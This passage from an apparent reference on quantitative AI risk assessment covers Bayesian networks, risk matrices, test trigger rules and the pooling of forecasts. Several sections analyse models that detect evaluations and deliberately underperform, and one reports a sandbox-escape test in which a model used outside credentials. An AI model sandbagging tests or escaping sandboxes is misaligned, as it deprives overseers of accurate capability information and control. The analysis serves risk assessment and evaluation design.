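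In the example with the hidden factor, a network would include the quality of the AI system as a variable with arrows to all four steps. Before any evidence, the attack has a 33% chance of succeeding. If investigators learn that the first step succeeded, the probability that the system is a good one rises from 50% to 90%, and the probability that the other three steps succeed becomes 66%, compared with 12.5% in a model with independent steps. Investigators can also use the network to infer the likely causes of an observed attack. The SaferAI cyber models can't be used this way in general, because they include only the probabilities needed to calculate the total.

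Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a small dataset, whose size depends on the expert's confidence. Suppose an expert puts the success rate of AI-written phishing emails against a certain defence at 20%, and the assessor counts this as ten observations. If six of ten real attempts then succeed, the estimate becomes (2 + 6) / 20, or 40%. If the assessor had counted the expert's view as 90 observations, the estimate would be 24%. The result depends heavily on the confidence the expert expresses, and the human experts in SaferAI's study varied widely in how well they expressed theirs. Some gave narrow ranges even when their estimates were far from everyone else's.

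A drawback of a full network is the number of probabilities it requires. A yes-or-no variable that depends on three others needs eight, one for each combination of their values, and a variable that depends on ten needs 1,024. The formula for alternative methods needs only ten numbers for ten causes because it assumes that each cause acts separately. An ordinary Bayesian network also can't contain loops, such as the one that forms when attackers adapt to defences that were a response to earlier attacks.

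The proposal cites the use of networks for ship collisions, chemical plant accidents and ecological risks as evidence that they can work with little data. It also argues that Monte Carlo simulation typically needs historical data, but SaferAI runs its simulations on experts' estimates, and a network without data needs the same kind of estimates. The advantage of a network is that it can represent dependence. Jackson and colleagues expect the first networks to be small or medium-sized and to answer narrow questions.

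### When more detail makes a model worse

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, explains why smaller models may be better. Most current models assume that their parameters are independent. Jackson and colleagues consider this rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. But ten parameters have 45 pairwise correlations, and the uncertainty in estimating them can outweigh the benefit of including them. Participants also warned that fine detail can make results look accurate when they depend on poorly supported assumptions.

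Suppose an expert's direct estimate of the total is typically wrong by a factor of 10. The table shows roughly how accurate each step of a chain must be for the product to do better, and so for the chain to be worth building.

| Steps | If errors are independent | If all errors go the same way |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Within a factor of 5.1 | Within a factor of 3.2 |
| 4 | Within a factor of 3.2 | Within a factor of 1.8 |
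| 9 | Within a factor of 2.2 | Within a factor of 1.3 |

If their errors are independent, experts can probably meet this standard for steps they know something about. If they consistently underestimate the probabilities of later steps, as in the multiple-stage charge, a nine-step chain is unlikely to be more accurate than a direct guess. The assessor can also make both estimates and investigate if they differ greatly.

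An assessor can account for dependence between steps without estimating all 45 correlations. If one hidden factor affects every step, as in the first example, the model needs only one extra number, for the strength of that effect. Even a rough guess at that number is usually better than assuming it is zero. If the assessor knows only that the effect is somewhere between a weaker one, which makes the chance of each step either 70% or 30%, and a stronger one, which makes it either 90% or 10%, the chance that every step happens is between 12% and 33%. That range is wide, but it excludes the 6% that independence would give. It may also be precise enough for the decision, particularly if the assessor only needs the right order of magnitude.

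### Several models that share an error

The workshop paper also recommends building several models rather than looking for the best one, because different decisions need different models. A model designed to show whether a risk has crossed a threshold may be poor at comparing safeguards. Jackson and colleagues suggest averaging models with different assumptions. If the models give similar results, the assessor should be more confident in them, and if the results differ, the assessor learns which assumptions matter. Two models might give very different figures for annual damage and still rank three safeguards in the same order.

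The argument resembles Karnofsky's case for cluster thinking, and it has the same weakness. If m models are equally accurate and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the error variance of their average, compared with that of one model, is

ρ + (1 − ρ) / m

If the errors of five models have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, averaging the models reduces the variance to 0.68 times that of a single model. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot reduce it below 0.6. The five models reduce variance about as much as one and a half independent ones would, so their agreement should raise confidence only slightly.

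Most AI risk models rely on the same kinds of capability tests, so they share a source of error. If evaluators fail to bring out what a system can do, or the system deliberately performs badly, every model that uses the results will underestimate the risk. Murray and colleagues expect that, in a more complete set of models, the probability that tests understate a system's capabilities would be the most influential parameter.

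Suppose three models give risk estimates of 1%, 2% and 3%. There is a 20% chance that the tests they all used missed a dangerous capability, in which case the risk is 30%. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30%, or 7.6%, which is more than twice the highest of the three. A fourth model that used the same tests and gave 2% would leave this estimate at 7.6%. The assessor has to add the shared error as a separate term because the spread of the models' results does not reflect it.

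A shared error distorts rankings less, as long as it affects every option equally. If all the models understate the number of attackers by half, the same safeguard still ranks first. But SaferAI's nine cyber models all leave out how defenders will respond to AI-assisted attacks. If companies would soon fix one weakness on their own, all nine models could overrate a safeguard against it.

Adding a model that uses different evidence therefore reduces error more than adding another version of the same model. A sixth similar model, added to the five above, reduces the error variance only from 0.68 to 0.67. Adding instead an equally accurate model whose errors are independent, perhaps one based on insurance claims rather than benchmarks, reduces the variance to 0.50 if all six get equal weight. If the assessor first averages the five similar models, as suggested earlier for similar language models,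 and then averages the result with the independent model, the variance falls to 0.42, close to the 0.40 the best possible weights would give.

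## Risk bands, risk matrices and trigger rules

Many institutions assess risk without a full quantitative model. Some divide risks into broad categories. For example, Touzet and colleagues describe how the United Kingdom's National Risk Register plots threats such as pandemics and cyberattacks on a grid of likelihood and impact. AI developers often use trigger rules, which specify the test results or judgments that will lead them to add safeguards.

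### A banded method for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. Assessors write scenarios in which an AI system causes harm, then give each scenario a likelihood band and a severity band. A table converts the two bands into one of ten risk levels, from 0 to 9. The excerpt below shows five of the table's nine likelihood rows, with severity measured in deaths. The method also has scales for money, jobs and other kinds of harm.

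| Likelihood | 1+ | 20+ | 700+ | 40,000+ | 3.5 million+ | 500 million+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 100% | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1% to 10% | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.001% to 0.01% | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

To choose a likelihood band, assessors split the scenario into steps, most simply with the three-factor formula from the start of this reference. If the factors for capability, misuse and harm are 50%, 4% and 10%, the scenario has a probability of 0.2%. With 60,000 deaths, it gets level 6. Doubling any one factor would leave it at level 6, so assessors don't need to agree on exact figures.

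Wisakanto and colleagues combine scenarios by taking the highest level, because an average would hide the worst risks. If members of a team still disagree after discussing their reasons, the team uses the highest well-justified estimate. Taking the highest level has two drawbacks. Fifty scenarios at level 6 give the same overall level as one, although a separate table shows how many scenarios fall in each cell. The overall level also tends to rise as assessors write more scenarios. If ten scenarios all belong at level 5, and each has an independent 10% chance of being rated too high, the overall level has a 65% chance of being too high.

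Assessors also need reliable reference points to choose the right band, but some published ones are wrong. The guide gives rolling a double six three times in a row as an example of a chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The chance is actually 1 in 46,656, which belongs two bands lower.

### Cox's objections to risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid that converts likelihood and severity into a rating. In 2008, the risk analyst Tony Cox argued that these matrices often mislead their users.

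One of Cox's objections to risk matrices is that they can give very different risks the same rating. Suppose a cell covers likelihoods of 1 to 10% and losses of $0.1 billion to $1 billion. A 9% chance of losing $900 million has an expected loss of $81 million, while a 1% chance of losing $120 million has an expected loss of $1.2 million. Both risks fall in this cell, though the first has about 67 times the expected loss of the second. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%.

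A matrix can also give the smaller risk the higher rating. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks, rated under a US military standard. The first leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the second spills ten pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the top frequency rating, but the small spills count as negligible, so the first leak is rated medium and the second high. Yet the first leak loses about 52 pounds a week, about five times as much as the second.

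Such errors can happen even when likelihood and severity are unrelated (Eight to Late blog, 2009). They become more common when likelihood falls as severity rises. Suppose a matrix splits both scales at 50%, with severity measured as a share of the worst possible loss. A risk that is high on only one scale is rated medium, and a risk that is low on both is rated low.

| Likelihood | Severity | Rating | Expected loss |
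|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 10% | Medium | 6.5% |
| 40% | 35% | Low | 14% |
| 10% | 65% | Medium | 6.5% |

In each row, likelihood and severity add up to 75%. If every risk fits this pattern, every low-rated risk is larger than every medium-rated one. An assessor who used the ratings to pick the larger of two differently rated risks would always be wrong, whereas tossing a coin would give the right answer half the time. In a passage quoted by Wolters Kluwer, a business information company, Cox accepts that matrices can be very useful when likelihood and severity rise together, but warns that cases where one rises as the other falls may be common.

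AI risks probably follow the opposite pattern, since small frauds are common and catastrophes are rare. The table from Wisakanto and colleagues can then also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. A 2% chance of 25 deaths gets level 5, while a 1 in 12,500 chance of 3 million deaths gets level 4, although the expected number of deaths is 0.5 for the first and 240 for the second. This happens because one step up either scale usually adds one level, even though the severity bands are much wider than the likelihood bands. The fourth severity band covers almost a ninetyfold range.

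An assessor can limit these errors by making every band on both scales a factor of ten wide, numbering the bands in order and adding the two numbers. Equal weights are correct because expected loss is likelihood times severity, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. If two totals differ by two or more, the higher total always belongs to the larger risk. If they differ by one, the lower total can belong to the larger risk, but that risk is then at most ten times the smaller one.

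### When an order of magnitude is enough

Wisakanto and colleagues defend bands as a way to avoid false precision about events that have never happened. They add that for a global catastrophe, even a probability far below 1% can mean large expected harm, so a decision may not depend on the exact figure. If the chance of 500 million deaths is between 0.01% and 0.1%, the expected toll is between 50,000 and 500,000 deaths, and many safeguards would be worthwhile at either end. Finer estimates may also add little information. In SaferAI's ransomware study, human and simulated experts' estimates of how much AI increased the risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

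A risk band is precise enough if the same decision is right for every risk in it. The cell containing the $1.2 million and $81 million risks covers expected losses between $1 million and $100 million. A safeguard that removed the whole risk would be worth buying for every risk in the cell if it cost $500,000, and for none of them if it cost $200 million. If it cost $10 million, it would be worth buying for the $81 million risk but not the $1.2 million one, so the assessor would need a more precise estimate.

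Bands are also too coarse for dividing a budget between risks in the same cell, or for adding up many risks. Thirty risks in the 1 to 10% band could mean anything from 0.3 to 3 expected incidents. Bands are unreliable for measuring uplift because if an AI system raises the chance of a successful attack from 1.5% to 9%, the band doesn't change, but a smaller increase from 9% to 11% moves the risk up a band. If an assessor multiplies bands for successive steps, the range widens with each step, so three steps of 1 to 10% each give a total probability between one in a million and one in a thousand.

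### Any test, most tests or the average

A trigger rule turns several test results into a yes-or-no decision. It can produce a false alarm, when a safe system sets off the safeguards, or a miss, when a dangerous system fails to set them off.

Suppose a developer runs five tests, and each gives a false alarm for 5% of safe systems and misses 30% of dangerous ones. If the tests are independent given whether the system is dangerous, a rule that flags a system when any test does will flag 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, of safe systems and miss 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of dangerous ones. The table compares this "any test" rule with others. For the rule that averages test scores, the table assumes that scores follow bell curves of equal width.

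| Rule | False alarms | Misses if the danger shows on all five tests | Misses if it shows on only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any test | 23% | 0.2% | 24% |
| Any test, with stricter pass marks | 5% | 5% | 54% |
| At least three of the five | 0.1% | 16% | 99% |
| Average score | 5% | 0.1% | 75% |

If the five tests all measure the same ability, the average is best. It uses how far each score is above or below the mark, so several near misses can add up to an alarm. If each test covers a different route to harm, one high score can mean danger even when the other four are low. The average dilutes that score, and a majority rule almost always ignores it. A rule that raises an alarm when any test passes its mark is then better, even when its marks are strict enough to match the average's false alarm rate.

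Third, an attacker might need all of the abilities, such as designing, making and delivering a weapon. A system that lacks one of them can't provide the whole attack by itself, so it makes sense to require a positive result on every test. But if the tests fail to detect even one ability, the rule misses a dangerous system. With the same five tests, it would miss 83% of them.

The acceptable rate of false alarms also depends on the response they trigger. A developer can tolerate a rate of 23% if the response is to restrict a few biology questions, but probably not if it is to cancel a release, especially since at that rate a developer that tests four safe systems a year would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

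### A weakness that all the tests share

The "any test" rule's 0.24% miss rate depends on the tests failing independently. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a dangerous system recognises that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms on all five tests. The miss rate becomes 10% + 90% × 0.24%, or 10.2%, which is about 40 times higher. Adding five more tests with the same weakness would leave the miss rate at about 10% but raise the false alarm rate from 23% to 40%.

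The shared weakness makes a clean set of results less reassuring. If an assessor starts with a 20% probability that the system is dangerous, five negative results lower it to 0.08% if the results are independent, but only to 3.2% with the shared weakness.

Some evidence suggests that this weakness is real. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on more than 1,800 scenarios that tempted Anthropic's model to escape a restricted environment. The model used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. However, it also voiced more frequent suspicion of being evaluated than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict, so the 3.1% is weaker evidence of safety than it would otherwise be.

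A different kind of evidence helps more than another test, as with risk models that share an error. Anthropic also monitors models during training and studies their internal workings. If one of these checks caught half of the systems that deliberately failed the tests, the miss rate would fall from 10.2% to about 5%.

### How Anthropic combined its findings

Anthropic's safety framework sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the higher one if it could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons.

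In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic treats the lower threshold as crossed but says it is hard to be sure. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 mark for concern. It scored 0.58 on a virology quiz with images, where experts averaged 0.22. But on a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, and even the "low concern" mark required all ten. A rule that needed every test to be positive would not have triggered safeguards.

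The evidence on the higher threshold was more mixed.

| Evidence | Result | Positive? |
|---|---|---|
| Designing RNA sequences and predicting their function | Above the 75th percentile of 57 skilled people | Yes |
| Predicting which altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble | Better than a standard protein model | Yes |
| Planning exercise with five biologists, each paired with an AI specialist | Graders could not reliably tell generalists from specialists | Arguably |
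| Ratings by weapons and biosecurity experts | No expert rated it equal to a world-leading specialist | No |

A rule that needed only one positive result would have put Mythos 5.1 over the higher threshold, while a rule that needed every result to be positive would not have. The result of a majority rule would depend on how the assessor counted the planning exercise. Anthropic used none of these rules. It called the automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" and concluded that the model fell short of the threshold, mainly because reviewers found that it had few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and tended to make mistakes that only experts would notice. Anthropic still gave Mythos 5.1 stricter safeguards than it gave weaker models, which reduced the harm that a wrong conclusion could do.

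The rule for the automation of AI research explicitly lets a model cross the threshold by meeting either of two conditions: the model could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or AI is dramatically speeding up progress. Anthropic looked for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress and did not find one. To help rule out replacement, it used an internal test on which it thinks a model able to replace the staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower.

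In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes the process behind such decisions as "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe". Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2, the next model, was below the higher biology threshold, but wants to know what score would have crossed it. On AI research, Mowshowitz disagrees with the decision, citing an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. That estimate was for a different internal model of similar ability. An order-of-magnitude estimate is too imprecise for a threshold near 2.

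Anthropic has moved towards overall judgment, and the version of its framework adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds, according to *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of an earlier system card. One reason to prefer judgment is that fixed thresholds go out of date. Recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, so the company no longer gives those tests much weight.

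The danger of relying on judgment is gradual drift. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 repeatedly compares it with Mythos 5, which was itself a close case. In the June 2026 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic called its decision on the higher biology threshold "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. If each model is only 7% more capable than the last, ten releases nearly double capability, though no single step looks decisive. A fixed mark, even an imperfect one, makes such drift easier to notice.

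Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also combines verbal probabilities. It considers whether Anthropic's models could have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. It rates this as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each of four lines of argument, and as "very unlikely" overall. The stronger overall rating is reasonable if the arguments are largely independent, but it double counts the evidence if they rely on the same sources. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and this could weaken more than one of the arguments.

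### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who follow it are expected to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, but they can use anything from a label such as "moderate" to a matrix or a full probability distribution. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them.

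The Code is stricter about decisions. Developers must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They may go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model, and assess it again. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers choose how much risk to accept, but must set the tiers in advance so that they can't adjust their tolerance just before a release. They can still revise their frameworks if they record what changed and why. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for AI research and new biological and chemical weapons.

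The Code doesn't specify how to combine several test results, so a developer could use any of the rules in the table or an overall judgment. It does require a safety margin that allows for tests understating what a model can do. A developer could provide one by lowering the pass marks, for example by 10% if the tests understate every score by about 10%. But if a model deliberately scores as badly as a harmless one would, no pass mark can separate the two, so this margin gives no protection.

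## Testing combination rules on AI questions that have resolved

The most direct way to compare pooling rules is to apply several of them to the same forecasts and score the results once the outcomes are known. Nobody can do this for an AI catastrophe, but many smaller questions about AI have resolved, such as how high systems would score on a benchmark by a certain date.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

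In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to estimate risks to humanity. Eighty were superforecasters, people with outstanding records on earlier questions, mostly about geopolitics and economics. The other 89 were experts on particular risks. Participants forecast from June to October, finishing a month before ChatGPT came out. They worked in teams for part of that time and could win prizes for explaining their reasoning well.

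The table gives the median forecasts for AI from a post Hadshar wrote with the institute. A catastrophe means more than 10% of people die within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
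| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The choice of pooling rule matters most when the probabilities are smallest. For extinction by 2100, the arithmetic mean of the two medians is 1.7%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.1%. For extinction by 2030, the arithmetic mean is seven times the result from the geometric mean of odds.

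*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the groups had four months to discuss their differences and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's mind much. If they had disagreed because each group knew facts the other lacked, discussion should have brought them closer together. Their failure to converge is therefore some evidence against extremizing, which corrects for information that judges have not shared. It fits better with a disagreement between rival views of AI, where the arithmetic mean is the better choice.

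For dates after 2030, the institute could not wait for outcomes, so it rewarded participants for predicting what the other superforecasters and experts would say. This gives each person a score that an assessor could use as a weight. The median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24% among the fifth of AI experts who scored highest, compared with 3% among all the AI experts. Among the top fifth of superforecasters it was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters. These weights would change the experts' estimate far more than the choice of mean would. But the top fifth of experts was only five people, and the score measures how well someone predicts other people's opinions. Superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom had discussed forecasts together at length.

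### How accurate the tournament's forecasts were

By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

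The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. However, the median did not clearly beat a formula that extended the current trend, and individual participants could not beat a forecast of no change. The institute thinks simple formulas did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly.

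AI was an exception, because it advanced faster than most participants expected. Experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to four results that AI systems achieved, and superforecasters gave 9.7%. Three of these were scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. Experts had given that an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Participants did not underestimate technological progress in general. For example, they expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did.

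These four results can serve as a small test of pooling rules. The next table gives the average Brier score for different ways of pooling the two groups' probabilities, with each result treated as a yes-or-no event. The last column shows what the scores would have been if AI had fallen short all four times.

| Forecast | Actual outcomes | Opposite outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 0.584 | 0.076 |
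| Arithmetic mean of the two groups | 0.695 | 0.038 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.718 | 0.034 |
| Superforecasters alone | 0.819 | 0.014 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized by 1.5 | 0.834 | 0.015 |

Extremizing looks harmful here, but only because it lowered probabilities that were already too low. If progress had been slow, extremizing would have looked like one of the best methods. The four results show which forecasts gave higher probabilities to progress, but they provide very little evidence about which rule pools forecasts better.

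The institute also checked whether participants who did well on the resolved questions gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero. This has a useful consequence for weighting. If the weights average 1, then

weighted mean = plain mean + covariance between the weights and the forecasts

With a covariance near zero, the two means are nearly the same. Weighting these participants by their accuracy on the resolved questions should therefore give roughly the same estimate of extinction risk as weighting them equally.

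### Forecasts of AI progress since the tournament

Other forecasts from the same period contain the same error. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. The results fell at the far upper end of the ranges the forecasters had given.

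More recent benchmark forecasts have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which 421 people, many early in AI careers, made forecasts for the end of 2025.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
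| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasters were furthest off on revenue, even though half of them expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did. The pooled forecast was wrong on both questions because most forecasters erred in the same direction. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate on the benchmarks as those who expected it later, so these results are no reason to favour either side.

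Some participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Between 70% and 87% of those ranges contained it on the benchmarks, but only 58% did on revenue.

The institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half of the variation in its pooled forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. The pooling rule therefore matters for forecasts of quantities. An arithmetic pool of the experts' distributions includes both kinds of variation, so it is about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's distribution. Averaging the experts' medians, their 90th percentiles and so on would instead give a distribution about as wide as a typical expert's. A surprise as large as the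 one on revenue is a reason to use the wider pool, at least for questions where experts are likely to share an error.

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast AI's "time horizon". This is the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The longest time horizon was then 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and superforecasters expected 3.5. Before the survey closed, the evaluator METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

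The superforecasters in this survey expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had predicted slower progress than experts. An assessor who gave experts more weight on AI questions because of the tournament's results would have been correcting for a difference that no longer exists, at least on this question.

### Two pooling rules on the same AI questions

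The forecasting site Metaculus has compared two rules on AI questions. One takes the median of its users' forecasts, with scores averaged over the life of each question. The other weights users by past performance and extremizes the result. Metaculus scored both rules on 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 questions about quantities, such as a date or a benchmark score. For quantities it used the continuous ranked probability score, which is the average Brier score over every question of the form "Will the answer be below x?" Lower is better for both the Brier score and the continuous ranked probability score.

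| Rule | Yes-or-no questions | Quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Weighted and extremized | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Forecast with no information | 0.250 | 0.172 |

The weighted rule did better on yes-or-no questions and slightly worse on quantities. In the comments, one of the analysts explained that users had been overconfident on the quantities where they scored worst, and extremizing added to the overconfidence. The weighted rule also extremizes, so the comparison can't show whether the weights or the extremizing helped on the yes-or-no questions. The results suggest that a rule tuned on one type of question may not suit another.

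Metaculus also simulated how luck affects such scores and found that even a perfectly calibrated median would have scored worse than 0.207 on these 64 questions nearly a quarter of the time. Comparing two rules on the same questions removes much, but not all, of this luck, because a hard question worsens both scores.

### ForecastBench and AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people, which makes it much cheaper to test pooling rules. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) reported that when ForecastBench launched, the models tested were significantly less accurate than the median superforecaster. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the best AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). On a scale where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect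 foresight scores 100, superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI system 68.8 and the general public 62.8 (Harford, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, 2026).

Contests with new questions had similar results. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, reported that professional forecasters still narrowly beat the AI systems in Metaculus's spring tournament. In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

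Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the matter, disputes how much ForecastBench can show. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that only a fraction of the questions have resolved, mostly those with short deadlines, and that an apparent tie in March 2026 disappeared as more results came in. The benchmark's overall score also gives equal weight to two categories, questions from prediction markets and questions generated from datasets, so an AI system can match superforecasters overall while trailing on market questions. For market questions, Good Judgment gives Brier scores of 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for AI.

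*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, found that 86% of winning AI forecasting systems combine several forecasts. That doesn't prove that combining forecasts made them win, since losing systems may do so just as often. In the same review, recalibrating forecasts improved the Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones.

Developers can generate more data by testing AI systems on past events, but the answers may be in a system's training data or turn up in its web searches. According to the review, several claims of superhuman forecasting are doubtful for this reason. Skill on ordinary questions also may not carry over to other kinds. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* came out in November 2026, the institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is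 if another happens. Multi-step risk models consist largely of such questions.

### How many questions a verdict needs

To compare two rules, an analyst takes the difference between their Brier scores on each question and averages the differences. Let d be the true average difference and s the standard deviation of the differences. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent questions needed is

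n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s / d)²

If two rules differ by 0.005 on average and s is 0.05, n is about 780. A standard deviation of 0.05 is realistic for rules that usually give similar answers. For example, two forecasts five percentage points apart produce exactly this standard deviation on an event with an even chance of happening.

| True difference in Brier score | Questions needed if s = 0.05 | Questions needed if s = 0.10 |
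|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 780 | 3,140 |
| 0.016 | 77 | 306 |
| 0.025 | 31 | 125 |

The difference in the last row is the same as the difference between the two rules on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions. Sixty-four questions are enough to establish a difference that large if the two forecasts were usually within about seven percentage points of each other, but not if they were usually ten points apart.

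All of these figures assume independent questions, but AI questions share one driver, the pace of progress. If every pair of score differences has a correlation of r, then n questions are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 50 questions are worth about five, and no number of extra questions can raise that above five. (Calleo's limit of about 15 for seed questions is higher because it starts from the correlation between the underlying quantities, which produces a weaker correlation between scores.) With s at 0.05, an analyst with these 50 questions could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.065. That is four times the gap between the best and worst rules in Sevilla's table of 899 Metaculus questions. If each year brought 50 new questions and a fresh, independent pace of progress, reaching the equivalent of 780 independent questions would take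 about 170 years.

However, score differences can be much less correlated than outcomes, and an analyst can reduce their correlation by choosing questions carefully. Suppose the analyst is testing extremizing, and forecasters expect a benchmark score of about 60% by the end of the year. If every question is about an unlikely result, such as a score above 80%, extremizing lowers every forecast, and fast progress makes extremizing look bad on all of them. If half the questions are instead about scores above 40%, extremizing raises those forecasts, so fast progress makes it look good on that half and much of the shared error cancels. Rewording a question so that fast progress means "no" would not help, because the Brier score is the same either way.

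### Why the scores say little about tiny probabilities

If an event doesn't happen, a 1% forecast has a Brier score of 0.0001 and a 0.1% forecast has one of 0.000001. The difference is about 0.0001, a fiftieth of the smallest difference in the table above. If the event does happen, the difference is 0.018, but analysts would have to collect hundreds of comparable questions to see even a few such events.

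The tournament's forecasts show how slowly the evidence would build up. The superforecasters' median forecast gave a 99.99% probability of reaching the end of 2030 without an AI catastrophe, and the experts' gave 99.65%. If that happens, the odds in favour of the superforecasters will be multiplied by only 1.003. Even reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would multiply them by just 1.11. An assessor who started out thinking the two groups equally likely to be right would then give the superforecasters a 53% chance.

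Finance has a related problem, even though it has far more data, with a new result every trading day. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) tested a standard method for comparing how accurately forecasts predict large losses. The method detected overly cautious forecasts much more easily than forecasts that understated the risk, and it had very little power to detect some of the latter. Someone who used such a test to choose between pooling rules could keep one that dangerously understates risk.

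It is also unclear whether skill at forecasting common events carries over to rare ones. Philip Tetlock, whose research identified superforecasters, co-wrote *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), which concedes that nobody knows how much the methods that improve ordinary forecasts would improve judgments of rare, high-impact events.

### Errors that averaging cannot remove

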